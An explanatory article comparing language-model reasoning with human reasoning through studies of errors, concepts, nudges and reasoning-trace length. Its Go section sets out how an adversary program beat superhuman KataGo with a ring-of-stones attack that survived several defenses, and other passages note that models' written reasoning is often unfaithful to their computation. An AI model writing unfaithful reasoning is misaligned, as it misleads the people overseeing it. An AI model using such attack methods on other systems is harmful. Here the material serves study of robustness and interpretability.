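# Do AI Systems Reason Differently from Humans, and Would Human-like Reasoning Make Them Safer?

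## What would it mean for an AI to reason like a human?

Large language models are AI systems that produce text, and people now use them to write software, prove theorems, give advice and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Much of their output reads like the work of a person thinking, but this doesn't show that the process behind it resembles human thinking. Cognitive scientists, computer scientists and philosophers study how closely the reasoning of today's AI systems resembles people's. They also study whether making AI reason more like people would lower alignment risk, which is the risk that an AI pursues ends or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend and would reject.

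"Reasons like a human" can mean several things. A system might make the same mistakes as people, work through a problem in the same order, run the same procedures internally, or sort the world into the same concepts. It can have one of these similarities without the others.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The input and output are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run a vast body of mostly human text through the network, which at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training procedure then slightly adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Nobody writes rules of grammar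 or logic into the network, so whatever it needs for good predictions has to form in the weights. Developers therefore know exactly what they optimized the system to do, because they wrote the objective, but they know much less about how the system does it, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts at a task and receives grades from human raters, a second model that imitates human raters, or a program that checks answers to math problems. Training then strengthens whatever behavior earned high grades. The grade often covers only the result. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, complain that training and evaluation "reward outcomes without examining the processes that produce them". But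 Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe some methods that also train models on the intermediate steps toward an answer.

A model that has learned to write out reasoning steps before it answers is a reasoning model, and the text of those steps is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can use the trace as scratch paper. But the network also performs an enormous amount of arithmetic to produce each token, and none of that appears in the text. Researchers call a trace faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer, and a fluent, sensible trace can still be unfaithful.

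### Three levels, and two adding machines

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. One of his examples was a supermarket cash register. The computational level concerns what the register computes, and why. It adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and a refund cancels a purchase. Those conditions define addition. The algorithmic level concerns how the register represents numbers and which steps lead from prices to total. The implementation level concerns its physical parts. A child who adds from right to left and carries digits may be using the same algorithm as the register, even though a brain and a cash register are physically very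 different.

The levels constrain each other only loosely, so two devices can match at one level and differ at another. The philosopher Ned Block illustrates this in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* with two multipliers that give identical answers by running different programs. Two adders can differ in the same way. To add 17 and 25, a decimal adder computes 7 + 5 = 12, writes 2, carries 1, then computes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and shows 42. A binary adder converts the numbers to 10001 and 11001, adds them to get 101010, converts the sum back to decimal, and also shows 42, so someone who sees only correct totals can't tell the machines apart.

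Ku and colleagues identify a language model's computational level as the prediction of the next token, its algorithmic level as whatever representations and procedures the network has learned, and its implementation level as the artificial neurons and their weights. They concede that neural networks blur the line between the last two. Nobody disputes that chips differ from brain tissue. Most of the argument about human-like reasoning is about the algorithmic level, and concerns whether a person and a model who can both solve a problem solve it in the same way.

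### What counts as evidence

Correct answers are weak evidence that an AI reasons like a human. Block's extreme example is a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a judge could type in an hour of conversation. He writes that it would have "the intelligence of a jukebox", even though it would converse as well as a person.

Mistakes are more revealing. If a fault makes both adders drop their carries, the decimal machine gives 32 for 17 + 25, and the binary machine gives 8. Marr used this kind of difference to study vision. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed an algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. They were convinced mainly by experiments on human perception that the brain uses a different algorithm, though they kept their theory of what it computes. Language models also make revealing errors. Ku and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-4, a model from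 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, probably because "30" is more common in written text. That pattern makes sense for a system built to predict text but would be strange in a person counting carefully.

Two systems that make different errors must differ internally, but two that make the same errors may still have little in common. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a review of the field, gives the example of quicksort and bubblesort, two sorting programs that put a list in the same order by very different steps. Language models are also trained on text full of human mistakes, so a model can reproduce a mistake without the process that causes it in people. And some errors reflect the wording of the question more than any lack of ability, which is a familiar problem in testing people too.

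Another kind of evidence is how the reasoning unfolds. If carrying takes time, the decimal adder will be slow on 8 + 2, which needs a carry in decimal but not in binary, and the binary adder will be slow on 3 + 1. Psychologists have long used reaction times in this way. For example, people confirm "a canary can sing" faster than "a canary can fly", and the usual explanation is that the second claim takes two steps, from canary to bird and from bird to flight. Reaction time is harder to apply to a language model, which spends roughly the same computation on each token, so researchers look at how many tokens it writes and what the trace contains. Li and colleagues compared 192,000 traces from 18 models with 1,346 records of people thinking aloud, coding both with a taxonomy of 28 elements of reasoning. This kind of comparison can show whether the written reasoning is similar, but not whether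 it matches the underlying computation, and Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that models' traces are often unfaithful. People's accounts of their own thinking can be unreliable too. People may say what they think the experimenter wants to hear, which is one reason psychologists began using reaction times.

Researchers can also study what happens inside a trained network, which is called interpretability. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) uses Marr's levels to divide this research into work that reads a network's representations and work that finds its algorithms. Researchers usually start by looking for correlations. In the decimal adder, an engineer might find a wire whose voltage goes up whenever there is a carry. That alone does not prove that the adder uses the wire, so the next step is to intervene by forcing the voltage up when there is nothing to carry and checking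 whether the total rises by ten. The equivalent for neural networks is activation patching, in which researchers replace the activity at one place in the network with activity from elsewhere, usually a run on a different input, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

This is the best available evidence about a model's procedures, but comparing them with human reasoning also requires knowing the human procedure. Neuroscientists can use light to switch chosen neurons on and off in laboratory animals, but not in a volunteer working through a syllogism. Claims that a model and a person share an internal procedure therefore usually compare a well-tested finding about the model with a theory about people that is based on behavior.

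### Measuring whether two systems share concepts

The remaining kind of evidence concerns concepts. A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes an input or idea. A pattern of numbers in a model can't be compared directly with a pattern of firing in a brain. In 1970, Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed comparing the relations among items instead of the items themselves. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) takes up this approach for language models. Two systems may encode "dog" in completely different ways, yet both may place it nearer to "wolf" than to "teapot".

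Representational alignment is how closely two minds or systems agree on which things are similar. To measure it, researchers collect similarity ratings from people and from the model for every pair of items in a set, then correlate the people's ratings with the model's. The example below uses invented ratings for four items, which form six pairs.

| Pair | People (0–10) | People's rank | Model (0–1) | Model's rank |
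|---|---|---|---|---|
| bat, mouse | 8 | 1 | 0.70 | 2 |
| robin, bat | 7 | 2 | 0.90 | 1 |
| robin, mouse | 5 | 3 | 0.40 | 5 |
| robin, airplane | 4 | 4 | 0.65 | 3 |
| bat, airplane | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | 4 |
| mouse, airplane | 1 | 6 | 0.10 | 6 |

The ranks differ by 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 8. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is that sum and n is the number of pairs, so here it is 1 − 48/210, or about 0.77. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The score is fairly high, but the model gives more weight to flight than the people do, which you can see only by comparing the separate rows.

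Ranks can be compared even when the two scales differ. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* gives another reason to use them. When two concepts are far apart, the exact distance between them inside a network is a poor guide to their distance in meaning, but the order of distances remains reliable. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, used the same rank correlation on the 1,225 pairs formed from descriptions of 50 actions. They asked some models to rate each pair's similarity from 0 to 1, and for others they computed the distance between the internal codes.

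How much a high similarity score proves depends heavily on the items compared. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built two systems that transform their inputs by different mathematical functions. The systems' similarity patterns correlated strongly on a simulated set of birds and bicycles, but only weakly on dogs and airplanes, though the functions were unchanged. As a simpler example, suppose one system sorts things only by whether they are alive and another only by whether they fly. For an eagle, a robin, a car and a bicycle, their similarity patterns are identical, so the correlation is 1. For a robin, a mouse, an airplane and a car, it is −0.5.

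So a single score on a convenient set of items is not enough to show that two systems share a mechanism. For studies of vision, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* recommends altering the images so that features that normally occur together no longer do. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) calls it the gold standard to generate data from a known model and test whether the comparison identifies that model as the source.

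### Like which human?

People also differ from one another in their concepts. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected similarity ratings and judgments about features, and estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings across the population. Participants mostly assumed, wrongly, that others shared their meanings. Meanings also vary between languages. A comparison of 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, reviewed in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, found that words for number and kinship line up well, but words for natural kinds and common actions line up much less.

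"Like a human" needs a reference person or group, and the usual one is narrow. *Which Humans?*, by Atari, Xue and colleagues, found that language models' performance on psychological tasks was closest to that of people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and that the resemblance fell steeply for populations further from that group (a correlation of −0.70). Those were older models, and the correlation may be different for newer ones. Wynn and colleagues took their value ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States, who they note do not represent everyone. The choice of group also affects how high a score a model can be expected to reach. A score of 0.77 against the average rater is poor if two random people typically score 0.95 against each other, but about as good as could be expected if they typically score 0.75.

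### Reasoning, concepts and motives

"Alignment" has two meanings in this field. Representational alignment concerns similarity judgments. AI alignment, as Keswani and colleagues summarize the usual description, means bringing systems into line with human preferences, instructions or values. The shared word makes it tempting to slide from one to the other, so it helps to keep reasoning, concepts and motives apart. Concepts are the categories a system thinks with, reasoning is how it gets from premises to a conclusion, and motives are what it tends to bring about when it acts. (The term implies nothing about feelings.)

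An auditor and an embezzler share the concept of an invoice and reason about ledgers in the same way, but they want different things. People who want the same thing can also reason differently. Two doctors who both want to give a kidney to the patient with the strongest claim may use different methods, one adding up points for each factor and the other applying cutoffs. Keswani and colleagues note that software for such decisions is often based on the points method, while many of the people whom researchers interviewed described something closer to cutoffs. The two methods can give the same answer for most patients but different answers for an unusual one.

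An AI that reasons like a human or shares human concepts may thus still have bad motives. Wynn and colleagues favor human-like representations but call them "helpful (although not sufficient)" for learning human values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked at what level, if any, a safe AI needs to resemble people. But alignment risk covers unintended actions as well as unintended ends, and an AI can go wrong without any bad motive. For example, if someone asks an AI agent to clear out old customer files and the agent's idea of "old" differs from theirs, it may delete records the business needs while trying to do exactly as it was told.

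## Do AI systems and people make the same mistakes?

Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common procedure than shared successes, because most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, built a measure called error consistency on this idea. Suppose a person and a model each get 90% of questions right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82% by chance. If their results instead match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, the error consistency is 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues found that people and the image-recognition networks of the time scored barely above 0, the level expected by chance.

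Even if two systems made many of the same mistakes, that wouldn't prove they use the same procedure, since a blurred photograph is hard for any method of recognizing objects. Tests are more informative when they change something that shouldn't affect the answer and show whether the same change leads both people and models to make mistakes.

### Familiar and believable material

One such change is to alter what a problem is about while keeping its logic. Psychologists call the resulting differences in accuracy content effects. The best-known example comes from a puzzle Peter Wason introduced in 1966. People see four cards showing, say, 7, 8, D and d, and are told the rule that a card with an odd number on one side has an uppercase letter on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. The answer is 7 and d, since only an odd number paired with a lowercase letter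 would break it. Fewer than 10% of people get this right, and the usual choice is 7 and D. People do better on a version with the same logic in which the rule is that a nurse must wear gloves whenever there is spilled blood, and the cards to check are "blood" and "no gloves".

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) was an early report of such effects in AI. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested nine newer models on 80 rules about duties and 80 arbitrary ones. All nine did better on duties, by 5 to 45 percentage points. The direction of the effect is therefore human, but the level probably isn't. Without worked examples, the four reasoning models in the group solved 40% to 70% of the arbitrary problems. (The comparison with people's 10% is rough, because most of these problems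 contained a "not", which can make them easier.)

The same experiment also examined why the models went wrong. Wason thought that people look for cases that confirm the rule. A later explanation, matching bias, is that people pick the cards the rule mentions and overlook any "not". A rule that an odd number must *not* have an uppercase letter behind it can distinguish the two explanations. People still tend to pick 7 and D, as matching bias predicts, and this is now the right answer. One model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a similar pattern on rules about duties. It picked the card that could expose a violation 55% of the time when the rule had no "not", and 95% of the time when the second half had one. This is better evidence that the model resembles people than a low score would be, because both go wrong in the same place. But on arbitrary rules, when the reasoning models wrongly picked a card,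 it was more often one that the rule did not mention.

Another content effect is belief bias, the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable, or reject a good one because its conclusion isn't. An example is accepting the argument "Everything with an engine needs oil, and cars need oil, so cars have engines." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models. Twelve of the models were more accurate when logic and plausibility agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was as large as 47 percentage points in weak models and under 2 in the strongest.

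The large gaps may be partly an artifact. Half of the arguments use made-up words such as "blargs", and the scoring counts their conclusions as unbelievable. The published totals imply that a model that always answered "incorrect" would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points without any influence of belief. Some of the bias in the weak models could therefore be a tendency to reject arguments, but the small gaps in the strongest models are harder to explain this way.

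Writing out the steps doesn't reliably prevent belief bias either. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models were told to ignore plausibility and reason step by step. They often still wrote orderly-looking arguments for the believable answer.

### Mistakes about soup and stoves

Card puzzles and syllogisms are unusual tasks, and models have probably read many published examples of them. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) instead compared 142 people with 46 models on short everyday scenes. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. If one word is changed so that the soup is on the table, the intended answer becomes "colder". The scenes covered 11 categories, such as compass directions, objects that move and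 objects that change state. Each category came in two forms, one with the outcome missing and one with the cause missing.

People chose the intended answer 71% of the time. The model whose pattern of results was closest to theirs was gemma-4-12b, a fairly small Google model with an accuracy of 61%. Across the 22 combinations of category and form, its average results correlated with people's at 0.89. Both people and the model did worse when reasoning about a painting to the north of Ali than about a city to the north, though the geometry is the same.

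Models match people less closely on individual questions. In a further set of scenes that differed only in an irrelevant noun, the correlation between gemma-4-12b and people was 0.40, which accounts for about a sixth of the variation in human accuracy. This is still above chance, and in 15 of the 22 combinations, the model's answers correlated with an individual's about as well as individuals' answers did with one another. Across models, the relation on individual questions also held after controlling for how common the word sequences were, so familiar phrasing can't fully explain it.

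Some of these mistakes may not be reasoning errors. They aren't just lapses of attention, because people in a second group who saw the same question again tended to repeat their mistakes. But the answers depended on what was on the table. With coffee, 79% of people gave the intended answer, "colder", while with stew fewer than 1% did. Nearly everyone may have assumed that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew, which is a sensible way to read a very short story. If so, people and models are similar in how they interpret stories, which is different from sharing a fault in causal reasoning.

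Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the source of the match in the models' attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. Some heads responded mainly to the content of a scene, such as a painting or a mountain, and others mainly to its structure, such as north or south. Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the match with human answers much more than switching off random heads did, while switching off the structure-sensitive heads reduced it less than switching off random ones. They conclude that the models give human-like answers because they match patterns, and that people probably do much the same. The conclusion about models has good support, although removing the content-sensitive heads also made the models less accurate, so some of the lost match may be general damage. The conclusion about people is an inference from behavior, without a comparable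 experiment on people.

The strongest models in the study fit the human pattern of results less well because they avoided mistakes that people commonly make. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, both well above the human average.

### Human-like mistakes that came and went

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave 455 people and ten OpenAI models a set of problems with tempting wrong answers. For instance, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, when is the cave half full? Many people say 30 days, but the answer is 59. The experimenters wrote new versions of the problems to reduce the chance that the models had already seen the answers.

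The earliest and smallest models mostly gave wrong answers that no person would give, such as "a lot". As models grew, they began to parse the question well enough to give the wrong answer it was designed to elicit, and soon gave it more often than people did. This error largely disappeared with ChatGPT.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
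| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

Part of the improvement came from writing out steps, which ChatGPT did in nearly all its answers. But ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right when told to give the shortest possible answer. The experimenters suggest that it had developed better intuitions, much as a person does after practicing similar problems. They also found that GPT-3 improved sharply when its prompt included solved examples.

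These results make it risky to generalize about whether AI errors resemble human ones. Within one family of models, the errors were at first unlike people's, then became similar, and then became rare. In the studies of syllogisms and everyday scenes, too, the systems that most resembled people were not the strongest ones.

### Mistakes that follow the training text

AI systems sometimes fail strangely on simple tasks, and some of these failures are mistakes a person probably wouldn't make. They are evidence of where a system goes wrong, but they don't prove that its reasoning is weak, since the best current models have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

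*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted such failures from the way developers train language models. A system that has learned to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood is irrelevant to the task. One test was the shift cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The same steps decode any message, whether it is an ordinary sentence or an improbable string of words, but the models of the time did much better on ordinary sentences. They also did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. For example, they decoded shifts of 13 places, which are common on the internet, better than shifts of 12.

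Reasoning models are a good test of this explanation, because developers also train them to solve problems. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on the tasks. It did almost as well on the rare versions as on the common ones. For example, it scored 99.9% when forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, and 100% when using the usual first letter. But o1 still did better when the correct answer was more probable. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

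Some of the remaining differences appeared only on harder material. O1 sorted ordinary word lists equally well in alphabetical and reverse order, but when every word began with "i", it did better in alphabetical order. It also wrote more hidden reasoning for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, though its accuracy was nearly the same. O1 is two years old, and newer models probably make far fewer mistakes on puzzles like these. But McCoy and colleagues point out that a near-perfect score can hide a sensitivity that harder examples would reveal.

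People also rely on expectation when they read, and someone decoding a cipher will guess the end of a familiar word. So this error may differ from human error partly in degree. But it seems unlike human error for a system that can state and apply the rule to fail about half the time because the correct message is an unlikely sentence.

### Are the two "very much alike"?

Some psychologists think the differences get too much attention. Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Minds*, reviewed 363 articles to argue that human and artificial cognition are "very much alike". In their view, critics who dismiss language models as pattern matchers compare them with an idealized human who reasons by strict logic. Real people rely on statistical regularities, shortcuts and approximations. Eyewitnesses can misremember events after a leading question, and models can invent plausible references.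 Both people and models are prone to anchoring, in which an irrelevant first number pulls a later estimate toward it. Tremblay, Marois and colleagues concede that people learn from fewer examples, adapt better to new situations and have bodies.

The complaint about idealized humans is fair, and the soup and stew results support it. The broader conclusion is weaker, because the review mostly matches errors by type. An eyewitness who remembers a car going too fast and a model that cites a nonexistent paper both produce something false but plausible, but that tells us little about whether the errors arise in the same way. The review also cites Hagendorff's results as an achievement of AI, but they show newer models no longer making a typical human mistake.

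A better test gives people and models the same task and measures the size of the effect. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) did this with a game in which players choose between baskets of hidden prizes and pay to reveal what is inside. A nudge changes how the options appear in order to steer the choice, without removing any options. People chose a certain basket 51% of the time, and 88% of the time when the game offered it as the default. People were easy to nudge, as the review would predict, but GPT-4o and three other models accepted the default every time.

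The default was usually a reasonable choice, so accepting it often helped. Random suggestions carried no information, yet when one came after the player's first choice, many models switched to it 42% to 77% of the time, compared with 25% for people. One model, o3 Mini, switched only 7% of the time.

Stronger reasoning models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people in how they responded to defaults, suggestions or highlighted information. But the results also depended on the amount of reasoning. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults. The rate fell as reasoning increased, and at the medium setting the models accepted defaults less often than people did. Because the rate passed through the human level as it fell, a model that matches people at one setting may not be using a human procedure.

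An evaluator who looked only at final scores would have missed most of these differences. When offered a default, people averaged 175 points and nearly all the models averaged 175 to 179, although some models had accepted the default automatically and most differed from people in how many prizes they uncovered before choosing.

### What people and models choose to work on

In all of these tests the experimenter sets the goal, but Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let the players choose it in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. In a game about alchemy, each player picked one of six potions and then tried to find its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. Some recipes contained clues to others. After 144 rounds, the players took a surprise test on all the potions. Nobody had offered them a reward for learning the recipes, so they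 explored largely for its own sake.

The experimenters compared 175 people with five models, running each model 50 times. People gradually tried different potions and learned to make them, and their approaches varied a lot. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept repeating it or performed surprisingly poorly. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to respond as university students in the original experiment, helped only a little. Even Centaur, a model tuned on psychology experiments, did not reproduce the human pattern.

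Repeating a potion that works is the right choice for a player who thinks the goal is to brew potions successfully, so it isn't a mistake in the way that "30 days" is. People seem to have treated the game as a chance to learn, but the models mostly did not. This difference matters if we want an AI to decide which questions are worth studying, because a model can be excellent at a task and still choose different tasks than a person would.

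Separate runs of the same model also resembled each other far more than different people did. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found a related gap between models and people in judgments of likelihood. Pooling all the models' answers brought them closer to the spread of human judgments, but not as close as people were to one another.

### Superhuman Go programs and the ring of stones

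The sharpest contrast with human mistakes comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet the adversary won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

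The adversary played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding the ring while KataGo failed to defend it. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of the time even when it examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

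In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added examples of the attack to the program's training. The improved program never lost to the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 92% of games. A later adversary still won 56% of its games against a newer KataGo that searched very deeply. The second defense was to train the program through nine rounds against attackers that kept improving. It learned to beat the earlier ones, but the last attacker won 42% of games even against deep search. Finally, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one to see whether the design was at fault, and that program was also vulnerable to the ring attack.

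The defenses stopped the attacks used in training and made some new ones harder, but none removed the weakness. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring that differed in its size or the stones inside it, which hardly matters to a human player. KataGo didn't learn the general idea from many examples, whereas a human novice can learn the danger from a short explanation and then recognize it in other shapes.

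KataGo was not trained on human writing, so we can't assume that language models, which were, share its blind spot. Comparing it with human players is also a little unfair, because nobody can train an opponent through millions of games against a Go champion who never adapts. Such an opponent might find strange weaknesses in people too.

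## Do reasoning models work through a problem as people do?

People slow down on hard problems, and reasoning models write longer traces on some problems than on others. One way to compare how they reason is to check whether the problems that take people longer also lead models to write longer traces. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, timed human volunteers and counted the tokens in a reasoning model's traces.

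There were seven kinds of problem, including sums written in digits, sums written in words, syllogisms, and short stories that call for a judgment about causes. The hardest were ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one colored grid into another and applies it to a new grid. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces correlated with human response time at 0.57 on average within a task, and at 0.97 across the averages for the seven tasks. Arithmetic had the shortest human response times and model traces, and ARC puzzles had the longest.

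The 0.57 correlation is probably stronger evidence than the 0.97. The 0.97 rests on seven points, and almost any method of solving problems will take longer on an ARC puzzle than on an arithmetic problem. The 0.57 comes from comparing problems of the same kind, and it accounts for about a third of the variation in human times. Nobody designed the models to behave this way. Evelina Fedorenko, who led the research, points out in MIT News' *The cost of thinking* (2025) that developers only want correct answers and don't mind how a model gets them.

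### The dispute over trace length

The journal that published the study later ran three letters criticizing it, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each. Hu and Wang summarize the exchange, though Yueqing Hu wrote one of the letters.

Marin Dujmović, who had earlier shown how similarity scores can mislead, objected that two systems can have correlated records without sharing a mechanism. A bird's and a car's travel times over the same list of journeys, he argued, would correlate because some destinations are further away. De Varda and colleagues replied that their claim was about how a reasoner allocates limited effort, not about a shared algorithm. They think the match needs explaining even if the procedures differ. Li and colleagues place the allocation of effort between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels.

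In a letter, Hu questioned whether a trace reflects the model's underlying computation, since the text might help mainly by giving later tokens something to build on. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can track difficulty even if the trace isn't faithful, and that people's spoken accounts of their thinking don't fully reveal it either. They had already pointed out that traces often contain errors or nonsense before arriving at a correct answer.

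Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) reported an experiment in the remaining letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*. They reasoned that if a trace's length reflects the work a problem needs, shortening the trace should lower accuracy. They varied the length of the traces of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on six of the original tasks, and in one condition removed the trace entirely. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six. They also looked at 12 sums. People took longer on sums with two-digit numbers than on those with one-digit numbers, but the model wrote about as many tokens for both. Vankov and colleagues suspect that models reproduce a pattern in their training data, where harder problems come with longer worked examples.

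Their experiment is good evidence that the model could have solved most of these problems without writing so much. It casts less doubt on the correlation itself. An adult who knows how to add will take longer over 48 + 37 than over 4 + 3, even though extra time won't make them much better at it. The training-data explanation is also hard to reconcile with a result Hu and Wang cite from earlier work. Models trained to imitate another model's traces matched human times less well than the model they imitated (0.34 against 0.64).

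De Varda and colleagues responded to the point about sums with finer comparisons within arithmetic, and Hu and Wang ran similar ones on gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b. They checked whether traces were longer for subtraction than for addition, with a carry than without one, with three numbers than with two, and with two digits than with one. The difference was in the same direction as in humans in 47 of 48 comparisons. That count overstates the evidence a little, because it is 16 comparisons repeated at three effort settings that barely changed the traces. Still, the result suggests that Vankov and colleagues' 12 sums were too few to show a small effect.

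People took significantly longer over carries when the sums were in digits, but not when they were in words. gpt-oss-120b's traces had the same pattern, but the smaller model's did not. In the example of the two adders, extra time for carries was a sign of decimal arithmetic. Longer traces don't show that the model adds in columns as people do, because a model that writes out a decimal sum has more to write when there is a carry, whatever the network does to produce each token.

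Hu and Wang's title refers to the effort setting, which users can set to low, medium or high. The correlation between trace length and human times across tasks was about 0.89 at all three levels. They infer that training determines how a model distributes its effort, and that the setting only caps the amount. They may be right, but the setting made almost no difference to trace length on arithmetic and only a modest one elsewhere, so the correlation had little reason to change. The statistical tests, each on 12 pairs of correlations, were also inconclusive.

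Other models respond much more to effort settings. Cherep and colleagues estimate that when the game with hidden prizes offered a default, GPT-5's reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium effort. Its choices also changed as its reasoning increased. A stable match in the gpt-oss models may therefore be weak evidence about models whose effort does vary.

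### Judgments, explanations and invented words

Sums and syllogisms have checkable answers, and models have practiced on many like them. A larger experiment used content moderation, where people often disagree. In it, 1,854 people and six reasoning models chose between two posts, and the experimenters made some choices harder by making the posts equally offensive. People took 31% longer on these, and the models' traces were 51% to 306% longer. Because the experimenters controlled the difficulty, this is better evidence that both people and models respond to close calls than a correlation across existing problems would be. People and models matched closely on average, but for individual decisions the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19.

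Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to rule out a shortcut. Some forms of syllogism are harder than others, so a model could learn to write more whenever it meets a hard form, without doing any more searching. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation of what one has observed, and its difficulty doesn't show in the form of the question. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "They had to make it seem like part of the act." Did Alec jump up in front of everyone, or did Alec's phone ring during a performance? (The intended answer is the phone.)

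Arthur gave 160 such items to 120 people, each of whom saw 40, and to seven reasoning models. Longer items take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing people's response times with the models' token counts. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. A single trace is noisy, as is one person's time on one question, and averaging 25 runs of gpt-oss-20b raised its correlation from 0.41 for one run to 0.55.

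But DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, also showed a correlation (0.20) when Arthur told it to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reached 0.33, but the difference was not statistically significant. All the reasoning models scored higher than V3, so training in reasoning may well strengthen the match, but some of the match seems to come from ordinary language modeling.

People and models also tended to fail on the same items. Human accuracy was 82.5% on the items DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models reason about the items instead of recalling answers. But with two options, 47.8% is slightly below chance, which suggests that a few of the "correct" answers are debatable. Some of the shared errors may therefore be cases where people and models chose the same sensible alternative and were marked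 wrong, as may have happened with the stew on the stove.

The match between human difficulty and the number of reasoning tokens disappeared in a task that depends on the sound and spelling of words. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) used invented words that look Italian. In one experiment, 60 native Italian speakers saw a real word such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism) and chose which of two invented words, *enfi* or *mavinchi*, seemed closer in meaning. In another, 60 different people matched an invented word to one of two real ones. The researchers measured difficulty by how long people took and how much they disagreed with each other. Neither measure was consistently related to the number of reasoning tokens that o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used.

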